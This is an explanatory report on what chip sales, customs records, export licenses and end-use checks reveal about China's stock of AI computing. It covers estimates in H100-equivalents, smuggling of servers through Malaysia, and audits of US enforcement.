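# Supply chains as a window on foreign AI computing: what chip sales, machine sales and cloud services reveal, and what decoupling would hide

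## What is there to see, and who is placed to see it?

In AI, supply-chain visibility is what one government can learn about another country's computing from the companies that supply it. Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialized chips working together, and no country makes the best of these chips alone. American firms design most of them, a Taiwanese firm manufactures them with Dutch, Japanese and American machines, and Korean firms provide most of the memory. Each company keeps records of what it sold and to whom. A government that can get those records can infer, with varying confidence, how many chips a rival has, where they are, who owns them and what they are used for.

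The main case today is what the United States can see of China's AI computing. Since 2022 the United States has restricted Chinese purchases of AI chips and chipmaking machines through export controls, which are laws that require a license to send listed goods, software or technology to certain countries or users. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs and enforces them. The controls reduce the trade from which Washington learns what China has. If either side ended that trade, which is called "decoupling", most of the suppliers' records would end too.

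### Why governments want the view

Enforcement is the most immediate reason. The computer engineer Ansari points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that chip controls assume officials can confirm who has a chip after its sale, spot chips moving through third countries, and stop barred users from renting equivalent machines. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities.

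Governments also want to forecast what a rival will be able to do. BIS justified its controls in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) by arguing that China wants advanced chips for AI models that would help it surpass American military power. An official who accepts this argument needs to know how fast China's stock of chips is growing.

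A third use would arise if the two countries ever agreed to limit AI development, because each would want to check the other's compliance. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips and their supply chain over searching for secret data centers. Few firms make the chips, whereas hidden sites may be hard to find and developers are learning to spread one training run over many buildings. The paper's scheme starts with a count of existing chips and then monitors them. Sales records collected now for enforcement could help check that first count for omissions, since inspectors would not know to monitor a chip that was left out.

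### A unit and a list of rules

AI chips differ so much in speed that a bare count means little. The common unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a US chip launched in 2022, measured by peak 8-bit operations per second. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion of these operations per second. The H20, which Nvidia slowed down to fit the export rules for China, performs about 296 trillion, so it counts as about 0.15 H100e. The unit ignores memory, so Nvidia's H200, which has the same processing speed as the H100 but larger and faster memory, still counts as one H100e although it runs many large models faster. US rules use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

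BIS's own notices and two law firms' summaries, Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), give the main US steps:

- October 2022: BIS issues the first controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines for China.
- October 2023: BIS tightens the chip controls.
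- December 2024: BIS extends the controls to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, and a separate rule on the customers of chip factories.
- April and May 2025: BIS restricts more chips for China, then drops enforcement of the Diffusion Rule.
- September 2025: BIS extends its blacklists to companies that listed parties own by half or more (the Affiliates Rule). It suspends this in November 2025, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to January 10, 2027.
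- January 2026: BIS begins to consider H200 sales to China case by case.
- November 2026: BIS requires licenses for chips in data centers that serve Chinese companies remotely, adds license requirements for five more countries, and formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule.

### One chip and its paper trail

Consider an H200 that ends up with a Chinese cloud company.

Nvidia's engineers in California design its chips with software from American firms such as Cadence and Synopsys. A software vendor's records contain the customer's name, the tools it licensed and the sites that use them, so they show who is designing chips, though an alias can hide the customer's identity. Cadence sold to a customer called Central South CAD Center, which BIS identified as an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology. The university was on the Entity List, the US register of foreign organizations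 that exporters may not freely supply. According to Miller & Chevalier, Cadence's legal team had spotted the warning signs and worked to drop the customer, yet the company went on exporting to an associated entity. Cadence therefore had evidence of the problem before the government could act on it. The company pleaded guilty in 2025, at a cost of $140 million in penalties and forfeitures.

The foundry, the factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, is TSMC in Taiwan. It has the design files, so it knows the processor's size and layout. It also knows who ordered the processor and how many silicon wafers it made. The January 2025 rule requires foundries to use some of that knowledge. BIS now presumes that an advanced processor leaving a foundry is a controlled data-center chip unless the foundry shows otherwise. Foundries must also vet new customers, and ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements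 Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes quarterly reporting that covers designers who hold only provisional approval.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor, comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Their sales records show how many stacks each customer bought and of which generation. HBM has few large uses outside AI processors and similar high-end chips, so a large order, whether from China or elsewhere, is a strong sign that someone is building them.

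TSMC then joins processor and memory on a single base, a step called advanced packaging. This is the first step at which the records contain a count of working chips, though outsiders have to estimate that count. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes how the research group infers the share of TSMC's advanced wafers, packaging and world HBM supply that four American companies, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. The group works from each chip's size, memory, packaging and yield (the share of chips that come out working), and compares the result with estimates of chip sales. The method shows a good deal about how much computing the world gained, but by itself it doesn't show where that computing went.

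Server builders such as Foxconn and Quanta in Taiwan, or Dell and Supermicro in the United States, commonly put eight H200s in one server. They need to know which chips went into which server for warranty and repair, and their shipping papers include the buyer's name and address.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits case-by-case review to exports from the United States. BIS still presumes it will refuse shipments from elsewhere, so an H200 for China has to go through the United States. An American laboratory has to test a sample from the batch before the batch leaves. The exporter has to tell BIS how many units it has shipped to American customers, because China's total may not exceed half of that number. It also has to describe the buyer's security and customer screening, and list the remote users in China and seven other countries.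 On paper, this file covers nearly everything an observer would want to know, but it contains what the seller and buyer declared before delivery, so it may not expose a buyer who intends to cheat.

Many chips reach their users through distributors. A reseller in Singapore or Malaysia has an invoice and a delivery address for its own customer, but if that customer resells the chips, someone else holds the record of the sale. No firm in the chain needs to know who comes after its own buyer. BIS cited the risk of diversion, meaning the movement of controlled goods to a forbidden user or country, when it added license requirements in November 2026 for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt, but Morrison Foerster notes that the exporter must report those sales, so the US government still has a record of them.

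The data center's operator knows which rack holds the chip, and the power company knows how much electricity the building draws, but the American firms upstream know neither. If the building is in China, both records belong to Chinese companies that American officials cannot compel to hand them over.

The user is at the end of the supply chain. A company that runs its own chips keeps its own logs, but when a company rents chips, the cloud provider has records of their use. According to Ansari, providers already record, for billing and maintenance, the type of chip, the hours used, the power drawn and the network traffic. Under the November 2026 rule, exporters and operators also need to know where a customer's parent company is based. A license is required when a data center, or a linked group of them, provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another country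 under a US arms embargo. That is about 760 H100e, a small cluster by current standards.

### Six questions, each harder than the last

An observer who wants to turn this trail into knowledge of a rival has six things to ask.

1. How many chips did the factories make? A few firms in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States know, and all three governments are on good terms.
2. Who bought them? The designer and the server builder know the first buyer, who may be a reseller or a front company.
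3. Where are they? Shipping papers give an address on the day of delivery. Chips can move afterwards.
4. Who owns them? Company registers in several countries may hold the answer in pieces. While the Affiliates Rule is on hold, exporters also have less legal reason to trace a buyer's shareholders.
5. Who uses them? For rented chips, the operator knows its direct customer, who may be renting on behalf of another company.
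6. For what work? The user knows. The operator can see power and traffic, and has to guess at the rest.

The difficulty grows because the answer is spread among more people, who are more likely to be under the rival's own laws. The facts also become outdated faster, since a factory makes a chip once, owners may sell it two or three times, and it can change users every hour. But when a Chinese company rents from an American cloud provider, Washington may find it easier to learn who the user is than to locate a smuggled chip in China.

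### Watching and cutting off

Whether a government can use these records is a separate question from where they are. The standard account comes from the political scientists Farrell and Newman, in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that global networks tend to concentrate because each newcomer gains most by joining the firm that already has the most connections, which leaves a few hubs that almost everyone has to pass through.

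"Weaponized Interdependence," a 2019 paper by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, describes two ways a state can use its control of a hub in an economic network. It can watch what passes through, which the paper calls the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could observe everyone. Or it can shut others out, which the paper calls the chokepoint effect. The paper's clearest example is SWIFT, the cooperative near Brussels whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's data and searched it for terrorist financing. Getting the data was easier because SWIFT kept a copy of its records in Virginia. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

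Farrell and Newman argue that a state can exploit a hub only if it has legal or physical jurisdiction over it and institutions able to use that position. A state may be able to collect data through a hub but not cut others off from it, or the reverse. The United States collected huge amounts of data from the internet companies on its territory, but it lacked suitable legal tools to order those companies to cut off other countries, and for a long time did not want them. In *Panopticons and Chokepoints* (Wilson Quarterly, 2020), Newman likewise argues that China and Japan have big markets but in many areas lack the regulatory capacity to turn them into leverage.

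The United States meets the first condition only in part for AI chips. The biggest hubs are in Taiwan and South Korea, and Washington reaches them through cooperation and its foreign direct product rule, which applies American law to chips made abroad with American technology. Its record on the second condition is mixed. BIS received $44 million more for enforcement in fiscal year 2026 and has asked for another $215 million, which would more than double its enforcement team, but Miller & Chevalier also found that it was processing licenses more slowly amid staff turnover and a government shutdown.

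The comparison with SWIFT is limited because a chip passes through TSMC only once and then runs for years elsewhere. Banks send messages through SWIFT every day, so whoever watches it gets a continuous picture. Cloud computing is much closer to SWIFT, since a customer who rents chips relies on the provider for every hour of use.

The two powers also work against each other. Farrell and Newman expect states that fear the chokepoint to leave the network or build their own, and they note that a less connected state is harder to watch. In their example, Beijing began to reconsider its dependence on foreign chips altogether after the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018. Every chip that China makes for itself instead of buying from Nvidia is one fewer in Nvidia's sales records, which is part of the argument for keeping the supply chain concentrated. Farrell doubted that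 the separation would ever be complete, telling the Wilson Quarterly in 2020 that both sides would disengage somewhat to protect themselves but that neither would manage to disentangle itself.

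## What do sales and customs records show about a country's stock of AI chips?

An outsider can estimate a country's stock of AI chips from sellers' accounts or from customs records. Accounts give chip companies' revenue, which analysts can divide by prices to get a number of chips, but they contain little information about where the chips went. Customs records list a country for every shipment, but they rarely show whether the computers in it contain AI chips. For China, both methods give roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing, although they use some of the same inputs.

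### From revenue to chips

Chip companies seldom publish how many chips they sell. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains how Epoch AI estimates the numbers. AMD, for example, publishes one revenue figure for its data center division, which sells ordinary server processors as well as Instinct AI chips. That figure was $2.83 billion for the second quarter of 2024. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told investors that the MI300, the main Instinct line, had brought in more than $1 billion that quarter, so the researchers estimate that Instinct made up about 36% of the division's revenue. They take prices from press reports and analysts, who quote $10,000 to $15,000 for the MI300X model. If AMD had sold only that model, $1 billion would have meant 67,000 to 100,000 chips.

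AMD sold several models at different prices, so the researchers also have to guess the sales mix. They combine their guesses in a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input from its plausible range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The middle result is the estimate, and the spread of results gives the range.

Nvidia's chips are easier to count than those of companies that build chips for themselves, because Nvidia has disclosed more about its total sales of recent chip families. Amazon rents out its Trainium chips but doesn't sell them, so You and colleagues began with two Amazon campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, that they believed held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips for the AI developer Anthropic. They judged this to be about half of all Trainium2 chips and estimated a total of 2.5 million. Their evidence for the two sites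 came from satellite data and Amazon's own statements, not sales records. For Huawei, they combined other analysts' figures, which for 2025 ranged from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis).

### What the accounts show about China

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in April 2026, is the fullest attempt to apply this arithmetic to China. It adds up four sources of computing and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

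| Source | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Top of range divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 1.4 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 7.0 |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 2.0 |
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 3.0 |

About 1.8 million H100e of this is in China, and the rest is abroad.

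Legal purchases have by far the narrowest range. One reason is that Nvidia and AMD are public companies that file accounts. Another is an accident of the export controls. After BIS restricted the A100 in October 2022, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese buyers, with slower connections between chips. When BIS restricted those a year later, Nvidia designed the H20. For a chip made only for China, the number sold and the number sold to China are nearly the same figure, so analysts don't have to work out which country each chip went to. ChinaTalk lists these legal purchases, mostly from Epoch AI's data:

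| Chip | On sale to China | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| AMD MI250X | before October 2022 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | after October 2023, to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | same period as the H20 | 32,500 | 21,500 |

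The four China-only models account for about 400,000 of the 463,000 H100e. Most of the uncertainty comes from the A100, which Nvidia sold all over the world. The H20 makes up three-quarters of the chips but less than half of the H100e. However, ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running finished models for users, because of its fast memory.

The other three estimates rest on weaker records. For domestic chips, ChinaTalk could use Chinese companies' reports, and it expects the prospectuses of firms planning to sell shares to reveal more. Much of the uncertainty is about how fast the chips are. For remote access, the analyst listed known overseas clusters, such as the one that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, uses in Johor, Malaysia, and added a multiplier for undiscovered clusters. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud providers what share of their computing serves Chinese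 firms, but none would answer. The smuggling figure is so uncertain that news of one alleged plot, by executives at the server maker Supermicro, raised the estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

ChinaTalk's overall range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million matches what you get by adding the four lower ends and then the four upper ends. The true total would be at either extreme only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If their errors were independent, the usual way of combining them would give a range of roughly 2.2 million to 4.0 million. The errors may not be fully independent, since the smuggling and remote-access estimates both depend on how much of the Southeast Asian trade has gone undetected.

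A companion article in ChinaTalk worked from the computing needs of Chinese models and reached nearly the same total. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running digest of the group's findings, its median estimate of smuggled chips would be about a third of China's computing. That implies a total of around 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China. ChinaTalk took its Huawei and Nvidia sales figures from Epoch AI, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two estimates were independent.

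A reader commenting on the ChinaTalk article pointed to a more independent figure, from a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration. The speech put the country's AI computing at the end of 2025 at 1.59 million petaflops (quadrillions of operations per second). That equals about 1.6 million H100e if the figure is for 16-bit operations, as Chinese statistics usually are, or about 800,000 if it is for 8-bit operations. The figure is a rough check at best, because the government may not know about every smuggled chip either and may count older machines that ChinaTalk left out.

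Estimates of who owns the world's AI chips limit how many a country could plausibly have. Epoch AI began publishing such estimates in April 2026 in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which covers the largest American cloud companies, the AI developer xAI, and Chinese customers as a group. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's world total when ChinaTalk wrote was 20 million H100e, which leaves about 5.8 million for everyone else. The top of ChinaTalk's ranges would put 3 million H100e in China, more than half of that remainder, which is hard to reconcile with the growth of smaller cloud companies in America, Europe and the Gulf. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) explains that these figures cover who owns chips, not who uses them. The difference matters because most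 leading AI developers rent the chips they use.

These estimates go out of date quickly. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that world capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, about 70% of the world's AI computing is less than a year old. China's stock may grow more slowly, but an April estimate is still a poor guide to December. Researchers also know less about what is coming. When Federal Reserve staff (2026) plotted Epoch AI's data on computing clusters by country, they treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds and left China out of their chart of planned expansion.

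### When the model name stops helping

China-only chip models are becoming a less convenient way to identify sales to China, because since January 2026 BIS has considered licenses for the H200, which Nvidia sells worldwide. License records can identify the buyer's country instead. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records of licenses that BIS had approved from December 2025 through May 2026, covering more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China. The Munich Eye's *US approved nearly 900,000 AI chip exports to China over six months* lists some of the buyers: 150,000 chips were for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

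At one H100e each, the rate for an H200, the approved chips would provide nearly twice the computing power of all China's earlier legal purchases. But the entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped," as EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) points out, so they show only how many chips could have been sent. ChinaTalk left pending H200 orders out of its count for the same reason. The applications may be more informative than the approvals. Companies asked for licenses covering 3.4 million chips, which at the same rate would provide more computing power than ChinaTalk's estimate for China's entire stock of AI chips. Some applicants probably asked for more than they needed because they expected BIS to cut the number, but the total still gives Washington an idea of how much computing power Chinese firms would buy if they could.

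### A bill sent to Singapore

Nvidia's accounts led to the best-known misreading of chip sales. In its annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, the company attributed $23.7 billion of sales to Singapore, about 18% of its revenue and more than it attributed to China. Its quarterly reports had shown the same pattern, and when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, many commentators took the Singapore figures as a sign that banned chips were reaching China through the city.

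Nvidia sorted its customers by where it sent the bill. The same annual report put shipments to Singapore at less than 2% of revenue, and explained that customers centralize their invoicing there while the goods almost always go elsewhere. Smugglers have used Singaporean companies, but the $23.7 billion billed to Singapore does not measure how much. A table sorted this way also leaves purchases by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries out of the China line, so that line is a poor guide to Chinese purchases.

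### Why customs codes blur AI chips

Customs data avoid the billing problem because officials record where goods travel. But officials classify goods under the Harmonized System, a list of product codes whose first six digits are the same in nearly all countries, and no six-digit code is reserved for AI chips or AI servers.

The US has a ten-digit customs code for graphics processors, the family of chips that includes Nvidia's AI chips. Many countries don't report ten digits, so *GPU Market December 2024* (2024), a commercial study of the trade, used the six-digit code for computer parts in general. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from a trade-data website, uses the code for processors and controllers as a proxy for AI chips, and another code for servers. Imports under the processor code, which also covers the processors in phones and cars, came to $304 billion in 2023. Nvidia's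 data center business took in about $47.5 billion in the fiscal year that covers most of 2023, so the great majority of that trade was not in AI chips.

A standard international dataset built from United Nations figures includes Taiwan in a group called "Other Asia," according to the website World Trade Atlas, so anyone tracing AI chips needs Taiwan's own customs records.

Chips also cross borders inside other products. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calculates that the US must import about 15% of the world's chip output on net. Yet the country reported only $40 billion of chip imports in 2023, or 3% of the world total, because most of its chips arrive installed in finished goods. AI chips usually travel inside servers, so customs records count them under the code for servers instead of the code for chips. The server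 code also covers ordinary machines used for email and databases.

Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports database, which Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz introduced in October 2026 and the group updated in November, gets around part of this problem. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so the researchers can start there and use customs records to follow the trade outward. They add estimates of what countries make at home. They find that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

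The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports that the US share of the world's AI computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but 10% of the computing power, so the average chip in China is only about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. That fits the sales figures, in which slow H20s make up most of the legal purchases.

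The 10% is also close to ChinaTalk's count of 1.8 million H100e inside China, which is 9% of Epoch AI's world total. Adding the chips that Chinese firms use abroad raises this to 14%, but customs data cannot capture those chips, because it counts a server in Johor as Malaysia's whoever rents it. The 72% in the US and the 71% that five American companies own are similar only by coincidence, because those companies also own data centers abroad and other firms own many of the chips in America.

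### The missing servers from Malaysia

When two countries trade, both customs services record the same goods, and comparing their figures is called mirror statistics. A large difference can mean that someone lied to one of the services. Investigators have long used this method to look for tax evasion.

In September 2026, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade between the two countries in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion.

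Part of any gap between export and import records has routine causes. Importers usually include freight and insurance in the value of goods and exporters usually don't, but that typically adds a few percent, and the gap here is more than 500% of what Malaysia recorded. Goods that leave in December and arrive in January are counted in different years, but this matters little over a two-year total.

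The more serious objection is that goods China records as "from Malaysia" may have been shipped somewhere else first. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) explain in *No Red Flags*, an article for SemiAnalysis, that China records the country where goods were made, while Taiwan records the country to which it ships them. Many Taiwanese servers reach China through other places, so China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records as exports to China. The same rule could produce a gap for Malaysia without any crime. If a factory in Malaysia assembled ordinary servers and sold them to a distributor in Hong Kong, who sold them on to Shenzhen, Malaysia would record an export to Hong Kong and China would record an import from Malaysia.

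This explanation is easy to check by adding the $0.6 billion to Malaysia's recorded server exports to Hong Kong, Singapore and other likely stops. If the total still falls well short of $3.8 billion, indirect routes cannot account for the gap. If it reaches $3.8 billion, the servers went to China through a third place, as smuggled servers also do. Under the origin rule, a server assembled in Taiwan that only passes through Malaysia should appear in China's records as Taiwanese, so the $3.8 billion may miss much of the transit trade.

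Transit and free zones could also explain the gap. Export statistics often exclude goods that pass through a country without formally entering it, so a server that spends two days in a bonded warehouse at Kuala Lumpur airport may never appear in Malaysia's figures. The shipment could still be illegal, because Malaysia introduced a permit requirement in 2025 for sending on AI chips of American origin.

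Misclassification is the explanation with the best evidence. In June 2026 Malaysian officials seized 72 AI servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport that had been declared as "computer components," The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reported. In October they stopped another shipment, worth $12.2 million, whose papers described the servers as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Both shipments were bound for other Asian countries. If an exporter declares components and the importer in China declares servers, the two countries' server figures will differ by the full value of the shipment. Clerks can also choose the wrong code by mistake, but such errors would tend to fall on both sides and partly cancel.

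China's figure, the larger of the two, is more likely to be right. Smugglers are breaking American or Malaysian law, so they have a strong motive to mislead Malaysian customs and much less reason to mislead Chinese customs. However, Chinese importers have sometimes inflated invoices to move money out of the country, which would raise China's figure even if no extra servers arrived.

Price is the best available test of whether the missing servers contained AI chips. Nanos and colleagues divided the value of servers from Indonesia and Malaysia by the number of units and got an average of $350,000 to $450,000, far more than ordinary servers cost. They put the suspicious trade in public statistics at $11 billion or more for 2026. They call those statistics infallible, which is too strong, because most of the 75-fold Taiwanese gap could come from the origin rule alone, and their case depends on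 the prices. Their data also show that the average price jumped in 2026, after the period that Juniewicz examined, so prices are weaker evidence about the $3.2 billion. Her description of the data as "consistent with" smuggling is about right.

Even so, the gap can be converted into a rough number of chips. If all $3.2 billion went on eight-chip servers at $350,000 to $450,000 each, it would have bought 57,000 to 73,000 chips. If those were H100s or H200s, each would count as one H100e. If they were Nvidia's newer B200s, at about 2.5 H100e each, the total would be as much as 183,000 H100e. ChinaTalk's estimate for all smuggled chips through 2025 is 452,000, so the Malaysian route could account for anything from an eighth to two-fifths of it. These figures assume that every missing dollar bought an AI server, so they are upper limits on the chips the gap represents, but Malaysia's total role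 could be larger.

### The servers that stayed

Malaysia's imports have attracted even more suspicion than its exports. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reported that Taiwan sent the country $1.87 billion of computer systems in March 2025, up from $402 million in March 2024 and $3.4 million in March 2023. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) gave figures of $2.74 billion for April and $6.45 billion for the first four months of the year. TrendForce, which called the goods Nvidia GPUs, took these figures from a news site that had taken them from a post on X about official Taiwanese data.

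A surge like this is weak evidence of smuggling by itself. Companies were building large data centers in Malaysia, and buyers were hurrying to take delivery before mid-May 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect. BIS dropped the rule days before that date. The four-month total is also twice the two-year gap with China, so most of these machines probably stayed in Malaysia or went somewhere other than China. But an analyst who estimates Malaysia's stock by subtracting its reported exports from its imports will still count any chips that left unrecorded. Smuggling through Malaysia to China therefore makes China's share of world computing look too small and Malaysia's too large, unless researchers correct for it.

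### Single shipments and university tenders

Totals don't identify buyers, so investigators turn to records of individual shipments and to the notices that Chinese public institutions publish when they buy equipment. Shipment records give the sender, the recipient and often a written description of the goods. Unlike a product code, a description can name a specific chip, such as the Nvidia H100.

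C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used both kinds of record. It searched Southeast Asian trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, or roughly the price of one AI server. It also searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The sellers lacked the usual credentials, and the chips were a small part of contracts worth millions. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and its defense industry. C4ADS also examined the ownership of Megaspeed, a Singaporean importer under American scrutiny.

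These numbers are tiny next to the others. The 50 shipments are worth less than half of one percent of Malaysia's missing $3.2 billion, and 56 chips would fill seven servers. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, since it counted only chips that the documents named. That must be right, because the search would miss a smuggler who wrote "computer components" on the form and catch people who were careless or thought they had nothing to hide.

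Within those limits, the records show that restricted chips reached particular institutions, including ones with military ties, years after the controls began, which totals cannot show. They also give enforcement officers names to investigate. Even a single case can be misread, because a notice of purchase doesn't prove delivery, and some chips that are restricted now entered China legally before the rules changed, so a university that buys an A100 in 2025 may be getting old stock.

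A six-month sample of 56 chips cannot support an estimate of the total. To scale it up, an analyst would need to know what share of China's restricted chips goes to buyers who publish their purchases, and how often those buyers name the chip. The biggest users of AI computing in China are private companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, which have no duty to publish tenders.

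## Can a seller's government verify where chips are after delivery?

Sales and customs records can suggest that chips have gone astray, but confirming it means finding the chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tries to do this with end-use checks. In a pre-license check, an official confirms before shipment that the buyer is a genuine business with a plausible use for the goods. In a post-shipment verification, an official confirms that the goods arrived and that the buyer is using them as promised. BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year ending September 2025, including 1,786 post-shipment verifications, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. That is a small number for a country that exports millions of shipments a year. Researchers have proposed cheaper methods, including software that estimates where a chip is, but as of early December 2026 no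 US law required chipmakers to use it.

### How an end-use check works

BIS specialists first search shipping records, license files and intelligence reports for risky shipments. Once a supervisor approves a shipment for checking, they ask the exporter for the invoice, the air waybill, the license and, if possible, photographs of the goods. They also tell the foreign company or its government that a visit is coming.

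An export control officer then goes to the site. BIS posts these officers at American embassies and consulates, and in 2025 they carried out about 88% of the checks. The officer looks for the goods, asks what they are for, collects evidence and writes a trip report that recommends one of three ratings. A supervisor makes the final decision.

- Favorable: the buyer has the goods and is using them within the license terms and the export rules.
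- Unfavorable: there are signs of a violation, such as unauthorized use or diversion to another user or place.
- Unverified: the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the buyer refused to cooperate or because nobody could find the buyer or the goods.

After an unfavorable rating, the specialist should add the company to an internal watch list and open a lead for investigators. After an unverified rating, the company should also go on the watch list, and BIS may put it on the public Unverified List, which makes it harder for the company to buy American goods.

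An unverified rating doesn't prove that anyone broke the law. A favorable rating describes only one visit, which the buyer usually knew about in advance, and the buyer can move the goods the next day.

### What the auditors found

The most detailed public evidence on checks in China is the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), published in June. The audit covered all 642 post-shipment verifications that BIS had approved for China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. It examined whether officials had made each visit, closed the file on time and acted on bad results, and compared the number of checks with the number of American exports to the two places.

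| Fiscal year | Exports | Verifications | Exports per verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,300 |
| Total | 9,349,553 | 642 | 14,600 |

Of the 642 verifications, 99 were still open in BIS's case system, and officials had never carried out 23 of those. They had made most of the other 76 visits but had not finished the paperwork, and half of those files had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases with bad results, BIS had not put the Chinese companies on its watch list, so they could keep buying without extra scrutiny. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. BIS accepted the recommendations but objected to the finding that its enforcement was inadequate, arguing that checks are only one part of enforcement.

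The 23 missed checks covered goods worth $1.75 million, an average of $76,000 each. An AI server costs several hundred thousand dollars, so at most a few of these shipments could have contained one.

The 642 checks cover about 0.007% of exports, or one in 14,600. This is not an AI chip smuggler's chance of getting caught, because most of the 9.35 million exports were not controlled goods, let alone AI chips. BIS also chooses shipments that look risky, so a controlled server should be more likely to get a visit than an ordinary shipment. AI servers built in Taiwan usually go straight to Asian buyers, so many of the chips that matter never appeared in American export figures. The share of China's AI chips that an American official has seen could be much higher or lower than 0.007%.

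BIS can do few checks in a year. Its 174 checks in 2024 had to cover aircraft parts, chemicals, laboratory equipment and everything else it controls, in the world's second-largest economy. BIS did not choose the checks at random, so they can't be used to estimate how many chips have gone missing.

A month earlier, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General had published a similar review, *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which covered 676 checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023 related to Russia and Belarus. BIS was already refusing most sensitive exports to those two countries, so its specialists concentrated on goods that might reach them through other countries. AI chips that reach China through Malaysia present the same problem.

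BIS rated 544 of these checks favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. It cited the nearly 20% that were unfavorable or unverified as evidence that the checks work. That is fair up to a point, but most of those checks were unverified, so they left BIS without an answer rather than with evidence of a violation.

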